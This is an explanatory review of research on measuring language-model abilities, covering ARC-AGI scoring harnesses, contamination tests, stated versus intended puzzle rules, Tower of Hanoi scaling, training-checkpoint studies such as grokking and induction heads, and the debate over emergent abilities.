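TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. For retained reasoning, the nearest figure for Sol is OpenAI's 38.3%, but that comes from the public games, which may not be a good guide to the hidden ones. A competitor in the ARC Prize (2026) contest found that results on public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard.

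TNW's headline is overstated, because Astra did much better than Sol under either arrangement. The adapter preserves the model's own work and does not supply a strategy for the games. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Astra could learn the games but often lost track of what it had learned when using the Standard harness.

Which score matters more depends on the claim. The adapter gives a fairer test of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because a harness that discards its reasoning adds a task demand. The Standard score is more relevant to whether Astra can learn the game while relying on notes it chose to keep. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should succeed with the Standard harness, but it plans to report both scores.

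The results also don't show which part of the adapter helped. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction may therefore account for much of the gain. Runs with only one of the two features switched on would show how much each contributes.

### Whether practice on similar puzzles weakens the result

Developers have reportedly trained some models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. This could teach the models the format and the kinds of rule to expect, though it doesn't give them the answers to the hidden puzzles.

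Beger and colleagues looked for such effects by replacing the ten digits with symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "%" for 5. The colours, positions and rules stayed the same. They gave GPT-5.2 both versions of the public evaluation puzzles twice.

| Test and run | Digits (%) | Symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2 | 63.2 |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8 | 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5 | 16.8 |
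| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5 | 13.5 |

The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is too large to be chance, since a score near 77% on its 400 puzzles has a standard error of about 2 points. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the usual digits because it had trained on ARC puzzles. But rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to process, for instance if several symbols merge into one token. Swapping the digits among themselves would test the first explanation, because it would remove any advantage from being used to 0 for black and 5 for grey while keeping the text in digits.

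Another check is to test models on new puzzles. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 puzzles on the 16 concepts in ConceptARC, an existing ARC-style set. Eight open models averaged 54.4% on the original set, which has been public since 2023, and 31.2% on the new one. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but some of the new puzzles may be harder. For example, a solver usually shows a count as a separate bar in the original puzzles but has to draw it over the input grid in the new ones.

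Each new puzzle has ten test grids, to show whether a model applies a rule reliably. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids but solved all ten for only 23% of the puzzles. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten for about 1% of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰). It seems to have worked out some rules well enough to apply them every time, and others only partly or not at all.

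Mondorf and colleagues also showed how much practice alone can raise a score. They trained a network with only 18 million parameters from scratch on these puzzles. It solved 17.6% of the test grids after training on three examples of each rule, but with 24 examples it solved 77.4%, more than any of the large models. Its score measures a different ability from theirs, even on the same test grids, because it had learned these particular rules from many examples, whereas the large models had to infer each rule from three examples in the prompt.

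Beger, Yi and Mitchell made 50 new puzzles by hand and tested whether models could use a puzzle's rule in five ways. The model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, create an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. On ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, five models from 2026 produced the correct grid 63% to 89% of the time but passed all five tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On the new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

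Part of the first drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 44% of the time. The second drop may reflect the new puzzles' difficulty as well as their novelty. The researchers place them between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, and they kept a puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it solved it. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort.

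Practice on similar puzzles therefore casts the most doubt on the broad claim that a model can handle any unfamiliar task. It casts less doubt on the claim that a model can infer a new rule for changing coloured grids, which the hidden puzzles require. To support the broader claim, a model should pass a new kind of test soon after the test is released, under conditions in which people can also pass it.

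### The right grid and the intended rule

A model can produce the right grid for a reason the puzzle's designer did not intend. To find out how often this happens, Beger and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, whose 480 test grids involve simple concepts such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". The models had to supply a grid and state the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

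In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples only because of how the designers had numbered the colours, and it gave the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude proposed choosing the second smallest of the numbers that appear least often. That rule happened to give the right grid, so ordinary scoring would have counted the answer as correct.

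The table covers grids given as text, and the models could run Python code. The last four columns divide up the rules that accompanied correct grids.

| | Correct grids (%) | Intended rule (%) | Unintended rule (%) | Wrong rule (%) | Not classifiable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
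| People | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell summarises the result as the models giving the intended rule about 70% of the time and people 90%. The human figure excludes responses where the rule was missing or unclear. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, people would have given the intended rule 74% of the time, about as often as o3. That is unlikely, but the exclusions make the size of the gap uncertain.

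People also saw coloured images, so they had no numbers to exploit. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given rows of digits might use some of the same shortcuts. But their main conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison with people. More than a quarter of o3's correct grids came with a rule that the puzzle was not meant to test, so its score overstates how often it identified the intended concept.

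This conclusion assumes that the stated rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles. Beger and colleagues support this assumption with their finding that the rule matched the model's own grid more than 90% of the time, whether or not the grid was correct. The incorrect grids are better evidence, because several rules can produce the same correct grid, while an unusual mistake may fit only one. Even so, a model could produce a grid in some other way and then find a rule that fits it.

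The models' stated rules also changed between attempts. When the researchers repeated 48 of the tests three times, only about 55% of cases produced a rule in the same category all three times. A stated rule is therefore evidence about one attempt, not about a method the model uses every time.

A stronger test would use a new grid on which the intended and stated rules give different answers. In one puzzle, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule would have worked on all three of the puzzle's test grids and on more grids of the same kind, but it would have failed on a grid where the bottom shape filled most of its rectangle.

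Asking a model to state the rule can also reveal an ability that its score doesn't reflect. When the models received images instead of text, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids but got 29.2% right. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could understand the rule and still draw the wrong grid.

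Mondorf and colleagues looked for shared concepts in the models' activations. They compared pairs of puzzles that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, with pairs that did not. At the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the effect was strongest, activations were closer for the pair with the same operation in 73.4% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most of the effect remained when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. This suggests that the model represents something more general than the appearance of each grid, but they did not test whether it uses that information to solve the puzzles.

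### Puzzles of growing size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, made familiar puzzles larger instead of inventing new ones. The researchers were at Apple, and several had worked on GSM-Symbolic. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

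Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. They also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek without extended reasoning. The versions without extended reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As puzzles approached the size where this happened, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their length limits. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

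*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the test did not separate solving a puzzle from writing out a very long list of moves. In its own test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models almost always succeeded when asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The table shows how quickly the demands of a written list grow, assuming the original limit of 64,000 tokens and a hypothetical model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

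| Disks | Moves | Tokens available per move | Chance of a list without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2,065 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 251 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 63 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 2 | almost 0% |

The token limit makes the solution to the 15-disk puzzle practically impossible to write out, but it doesn't explain why models began to fail at about eight disks. Small errors that add up over many moves explain those failures better. In one comparison, Claude made its first mistake with ten disks after about 100 moves.

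Another of the original experiments suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out the solution. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models a step-by-step procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The models no longer had to find a plan, so they must have failed to follow one, which is a different limitation from being unable to work out a solution.

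The models that succeeded by writing a program may have recalled it from their training data, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. Asking for a program removes the need to write out a long list of moves, but it brings back the problem of memorization that larger puzzles were meant to avoid. The *Comment* also describes its tests as preliminary.

In the river puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the original tests included versions with no solution. With *N* pairs and a boat for *k* people, a solution exists only if:

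k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1

Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that held three whenever there were more than three pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible. Failures on those puzzles are not evidence about reasoning. But Claude also failed the puzzle with three pairs and a boat that held two, which can be solved in 11 moves, even though it could almost always complete the 31 moves for five disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The number of moves alone can't explain that difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training.

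*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated two of the experiments. The models it tested still began to fail at about eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could write the solution in shorter stages. They solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but these puzzles are less difficult than their size suggests. With that many pairs, a solution exists only if the boat holds at least four, so one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but this repetitive method may be easier to find than the 11 crossings that three pairs need in a smaller boat.

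All these results come from models released by mid-2025, and there do not appear to be comparable published results for models from 2026. A new test could separate the explanations by starting the Tower of Hanoi from a random legal arrangement of disks and asking only for the next ten moves. Recall would help less because most published solutions start with all the disks on one peg. The answer would also be short regardless of the number of disks. A model that did well on this test but failed to give the full list of moves would have a problem with long answers. If it failed on the ten moves too, answer length could not explain that failure.

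## Following a capability through training

Two finished models can get the same score on a test even if one memorised the answers and the other learned a method. Their checkpoints can show which model did which. A model's scores on the same test at successive checkpoints are its developmental trajectory on that task.

### Which checkpoints exist and how researchers sample them

Much of this research uses Pythia, a family of open models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) designed for studying training. The models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They all trained on the same text in the same order, and researchers can look up exactly which text a model had processed by each checkpoint.

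Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. They cover the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. A step is one adjustment of the parameters, based on about 2 million tokens of text. The early checkpoints are close together because models change fastest at the start.

The first release of OLMo, another open model family, included more than 500 checkpoints per model, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools for seeing the training text at each step, according to *OLMo* (2024). Its successors also have checkpoints from later stages of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses some of these checkpoints, from OLMo 2's post-training and from three successive training stages of OLMo 3.

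Comparing models of several sizes shows whether a pattern depends on scale, and comparing runs with different random seeds shows whether it appeared by chance in one run. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also compares models from different families, including one trained mainly on code and another mainly on ordinary text.

Following a model through training can show the order in which it acquires abilities, whether a change in its behaviour coincides with a change inside the model, and whether an ability lasts. Researchers can also test directly for memorisation by finding the step at which a test item occurred in the training data and comparing the model's accuracy on that item just before and just after, with similar unseen items as a control.

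Models can lose abilities as training continues. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, studied six Pythia models and four small models of their own on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. For the Pythia models, 22% of the learning curves for individual sets never settled or ended below an earlier level. Averages over related sets hid many of these reversals. The 22% figure is approximate because the researchers classified the curves partly by eye.

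### A network that memorised first and generalised later

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a much smaller network and knew every example in its training data. The task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves a remainder of 13.

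There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them, about 3,800 pairs, and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

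By analysing the finished network's parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it added. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the two angles. Going past the top of the circle has the same effect as subtracting 113. The network's support for a possible answer *c* is approximately a sum of waves:

support for c ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

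Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, *k* is the frequency of a wave and αₖ is its weight. Every wave peaks when *c* is the correct answer. With only one wave, some wrong answers would receive 99.8% as much support as the right one. The network used five frequencies, and the wrong answers that get nearly full support differ from one frequency to the next, so the right answer stands out.

To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the network's output and measured the loss, the error that training is designed to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was making the network's predictions slightly worse.

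They then applied their findings to earlier stages of training, using two new measures. Restricted loss is the error when only the five frequencies are kept, and it shows how well the new method works by itself. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed, and it shows how well the network can still answer from memory.

| Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
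|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorisation) | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (the method forms) | Still high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle period, the network's scores on the training pairs and the unseen pairs hardly changed. But the rise in excluded loss shows that it was relying less on memory and more on the new method, even for the pairs it had memorised. An ordinary test of the training pairs could not have detected this shift, because the network answered them correctly throughout.

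The sudden jump came when the network lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the new method on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Once complete, the new method needed smaller parameters than memorisation did. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never generalised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes later work that explained grokking as a competition between the two solutions. That account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data.

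So a network can have most of a working method and still fail a test of it. It can also have memorised answers and a method at the same time, so the question of whether it memorised or understood may have no single answer at a given checkpoint. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the change in this network a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. That description is reasonable for sums modulo 113, but the network cannot represent any other modulus, so its capability is very narrow.

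Doing the same for a large language model would be hard. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find out which frequencies to measure, and their measures could not predict when the jump would come. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, even for a network that did only one simple task.

### Induction heads and the problem with timing

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads in a transformer that continue repeated patterns. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which records at each token which token came before it. The induction head can then find the token that followed "cat" last time. This works even for sequences that never occurred in the training data, so it is a general method and not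 a memory of particular phrases.

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads are important for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its prompt to do better on later parts. Summarising the evidence in *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) write that the heads emerge in training at the same time as a marked improvement in in-context learning, and that disabling them makes in-context learning worse.

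The second kind of evidence needs a control, because disabling any part of a model might do some damage. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) includes one for predicting artificial sequences. With their induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect.

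Timing alone is weaker evidence, because so many things improve early in training that two of them can easily change together without either causing the other. Disabling an attention head in a finished model is better evidence, but it shows only that the finished model depends on the head. The model might have learned the same ability another way if the head had never formed. To find out, researchers have to intervene during training.

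### Suppressing a structure while the model learns

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) follows a capability through training in BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. In a fully trained BERT model, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. If "nests" is hidden in the phrase "builds ugly nests", one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds".

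These specialised heads appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps into training. Soon afterwards, the model's accuracy on BLiMP began to rise quickly. The order was the same in several runs with different random seeds. The changes were also sudden on continuous measures, so pass-or-fail scoring had not created them.

To test whether the heads mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that training minimises:

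new loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses the specialised heads, while a negative λ encourages them. The table gives averages over three runs of each version after 100,000 steps. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of general language tasks.

| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss (lower is better) | GLUE score (%) | BLiMP accuracy (%) |
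|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 59 | 74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69 | 67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74 | 75 |

Suppressing the heads lowered BLiMP accuracy and also made the model worse at predicting words. Encouraging the heads harmed word prediction and GLUE scores even more, but did not lower BLiMP accuracy. This makes it more likely that the fall in BLiMP accuracy came from losing the grammatical attention than from general damage to the model. Penalising attention between unrelated words by a similar amount would be a further control.

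Chen and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that stopping the heads from forming makes the model learn less grammar. Their conclusion that the heads are necessary for grammatical capabilities is too strong for BLiMP as a whole, since the model without them still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. They acknowledge that the model eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar.

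Observing only the finished models would not have supported even that conclusion, because across random seeds, models with more of this structure did not do better. The structure could have been a side effect of training, or it could have been useful early on and later become redundant.

When the researchers suppressed the heads, the model began to improve by another strategy at about step 6,000. If they ended the suppression well before then, the heads appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model did slightly better, although the advantage disappeared with longer training. If they waited too long, the usual surge in grammatical attention never came. The model did worst when they ended the suppression while it was switching strategies.

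### Finding stages without knowing what to look for

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the local learning coefficient to look for stages of training. The coefficient measures how precisely a model's parameters must be set to keep its loss low. This approach doesn't require knowing a network's method in advance, which Nanda and colleagues needed in order to track how that method developed, or choosing an internal structure to measure, as Chen and colleagues had to.

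Suppose the parameters are at a point where the loss is as low as it can be nearby. The volume of surrounding parameter settings with a loss at most ε higher is V(ε). For small ε, leaving out a possible logarithmic factor:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

Here *c* is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. If a model has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and the loss is x² + y², the acceptable settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only x², *y* doesn't matter, so the acceptable settings form a strip 2√ε wide and λ is ½. A lower coefficient means more changes to the parameters leave the loss almost unaffected, so the model is simpler in this sense.

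The researchers estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small language model with 3 million parameters. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the coefficient stopped rising or falling. They then used other measurements to find out what the model learned in each stage:

1. It learned which tokens tend to follow one another.
2. It learned longer phrases and began to use the position of each token.
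3. The first part of the mechanism behind induction heads began to form.
4. The induction heads were complete, and in-context learning improved.
5. Training settled down.

The coefficient is useful because many of the stages were invisible in the loss curve. But it shows only when something changed, so researchers still need tests for particular abilities to find out what the model learned. The direction of its changes can also be hard to interpret. It usually rose as the model gained an ability, but it fell in the third stage, and the researchers could not explain why. The theory also assumes that the parameters are at a low point of the loss, which is not generally true in the middle of training. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence of a link between this kind of simplicity and development.

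### Phases that different models have in common

Those stages came from one small model. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) looked for common stages in 1,418 checkpoints from many models, including transformers and two other network designs, Mamba and RWKV. They measured the log probability each checkpoint gave to words in ordinary sentences that were not in the models' training data.

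They then tried to predict these log probabilities from three simple quantities: how common a word is, its 5-gram probability (based on how often it follows the preceding four words in a large body of text), and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it.

All the models went through similar phases. At first, their predictions increasingly followed how common each word was. Then word frequency became less important and the preceding four words became more important. After that, the balance changed more slowly. The three quantities together explained 86% to 98% of the variation at the peak of the first phase, and at least half at all times after the earliest steps. Models with different designs that trained on the same text agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards.

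In the earlier example, a model should prefer "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" to the version with "is". An early checkpoint, still in the first phase, would tend to favour whichever verb is more common, so a right answer would be weak evidence that it had learned the grammar. The larger Pythia models began to beat smaller ones on standard benchmarks only in the last phase, as the simple quantities explained less of their behaviour.

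A fluent speaker expects common words and familiar phrases more often than rare ones, so any good predictor should agree with these quantities to some extent. The high percentages therefore do not show that the models work by counting words. The evidence for the other designs, Mamba and RWKV, is also limited, because those models had at most 169 million parameters and trained for only 4,000 steps.

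### Learning to tell two meanings apart

Rivière and Trott followed a capability through training and also tested it by changing the input and the model. They studied words with more than one meaning, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". People had rated how closely related the word's meanings were in pairs of sentences. The researchers compared the model's internal representations of the word in each pair and measured how much of the variation in the human ratings this comparison explained (R²).

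At the end of training, R² was 0.15 for the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, 0.52 for the 410-million-parameter model and 0.60 for the best model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. The human benchmark was 0.64. Performance jumped at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The smallest model was close to its final score by step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, while larger models kept improving. The exact timing is uncertain because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. A model processes about a billion tokens in that interval, so a gradual improvement would look like a jump.

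Certain attention heads began to attend to the helpful word, such as "marinated", at about the same time. Their attention explained up to 77% of the change in performance over training. But in the smallest model, the logarithm of the training step alone explained about 85%, so almost anything that grew steadily in early training would have correlated strongly with performance.

The researchers therefore changed the sentences. In "friendly sort of lamb", the helpful word no longer comes directly before "lamb". One of the smallest model's two main heads now attended to "of", which suggests that it mostly attended to whatever word came just before. The other still attended to "friendly", but neither kept working reliably when the helpful word was a verb. The model with 410 million parameters had several heads that attended to the helpful word in all these cases.

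Rivière and Trott also disabled the heads at each checkpoint. In the smallest model, the score fell further than when they disabled other heads in the same layer, by an average of 21% of the intact model's score. One head mattered more early in training and the other later, which a test of the finished model could not have shown. In the larger model the effect was tiny, and there was none in the layer that represented the meanings best. Other heads may have been able to do the same work. So the heads that best fit the description of a general method did not have the clearest causal role.

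### Comparing models with children

Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, asked whether models acquire abilities in the same order as children. They tested 1,232 Pythia checkpoints on four kinds of task:

- grammar, using BLiMP
- reasoning about patterns, using a text version of Raven's matrices, in which the solver completes a grid of shapes
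- numbers, by checking whether the model represents 2 and 9 as less alike than 8 and 9, since people find numbers that are further apart easier to compare
- concepts, by checking whether the model treats a sparrow as a more typical bird than a penguin

The models improved steadily on each task during a limited period of training. Grammar improved mainly between 250 million and 7 billion tokens, and pattern reasoning between 1 and 20 billion. Within grammar, the models improved first on word forms, then on sentence structure, then on meaning. Scores on numbers and concepts became unstable after the period of improvement.

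Shah and colleagues note that children also acquire language early, while reasoning about new patterns develops from elementary school through adolescence. They describe the match as weak. The two periods overlap, and a random ordering of two abilities would match the children's half the time. The tasks also differ in format. BLiMP compares two short sentences, but the text version of Raven's matrices contains many groups of numbers, so a model might be able to reason about patterns before it can handle that format.

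The same problem affects any claim about the order in which a model acquires abilities. The OLMo checkpoints that Hu and Frank tested, described earlier, improved sooner on versions of a test with fewer task demands, although all versions were supposed to measure the same ability. A trajectory therefore shows when a model succeeds on a particular test, which happens earlier if the test is easier. To claim that one ability develops before another, researchers should measure each in several formats and check that the order stays the same.

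Studies that follow a capability through training need models from more than one family. Most of the language-model studies described here use Pythia, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the order of its training text could have shaped the trajectories they found. Agreement between several studies of Pythia cannot rule that out. OLMo can serve as a separate check. Amber, another open model, has 360 checkpoints, but they are too far apart, at intervals of 4 billion tokens, and only one falls within the period when Pythia's grammar improved most.

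Outsiders usually have no checkpoints for the strongest commercial models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) acknowledges that open models trailed the best models, although it reports that post-trained OLMo 2 models could compete with GPT-4o mini. An open model's training trajectory can suggest how a stronger model might have learned an ability, but it cannot show whether the stronger model learned it the same way.

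## Whether capabilities appear suddenly

The sudden improvements described so far happened while a single model trained. Researchers have also reported them across models of different sizes, where small models do no better than chance on a task and a larger one does well. If these jumps are real, tests of today's models may not predict what larger ones will be able to do. Critics reply that the scoring rule creates many of the jumps.

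### Abilities missing from smaller models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that other researchers use the word for any ability that developers did not explicitly train. The dispute over sudden jumps concerns only the first meaning.

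One of the curves that Wei and colleagues collected shows accuracy on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, with two solved examples in each prompt. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at 68 billion.

The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. A version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason.

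### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a model can improve steadily while its score leaps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance of a correct answer = p¹⁰

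| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A model in the first row would score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time and so seem to have no ability. The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the general effect doesn't depend on it.

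Multiple-choice scoring can also make gradual improvement look sudden, even without long answers. If the probability a model gives to the correct one of two options rises from 45% to 55%, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that an average over easy and hard questions can show a threshold even if performance on each kind changes more smoothly.

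Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As model size increased, accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer. On this measure, the improvement was smooth. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

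Four models are too few to show whether arithmetic ability appears suddenly, because a jump could still lie in the wide gap between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Edit distance can also improve without much improvement in arithmetic. A model might learn that the sum of 6,482 and 2,951 has four digits and begins with 8 or 9. It would then get fewer digits wrong without knowing how to carry.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure would be more informative if we also knew what share of all the tasks use those rules. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice scores with the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's probabilities.

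Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. In a family of small networks, the larger ones were steadily better at reconstructing photographs. When the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they do not claim that scoring rules created all the jumps reported elsewhere.

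Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They still thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because it did not let anyone predict when scores would jump.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly on one measure and gradually on another. A jump in the share of fully correct answers matters to someone who needs correct sums, whatever caused it, because a sum with nine of its ten digits right is useless to them. The gradual measure is more useful for predicting the next model's score.

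### Jumps that remain with continuous scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. This loss is the average negative log probability that a model assigns to the correct next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the correct token.

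The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese. On these four, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its score climbed gradually. Models of different sizes had similar scores at the same loss.

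Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option also stayed at chance level until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but this didn't mean that the models had begun to learn the answers. For one question with four options, the score is:

Brier score = (1 − probability of the right option)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong options

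On a four-option question, a model that gives every option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that puts all its confidence in one option at random scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.5. The second model could halve its error just by becoming less confident. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75. The smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA needs the same comparison with a model that gives every option equal probability.

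In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also report that jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, remained when they scored probabilities. Scoring rules therefore cannot explain every jump.

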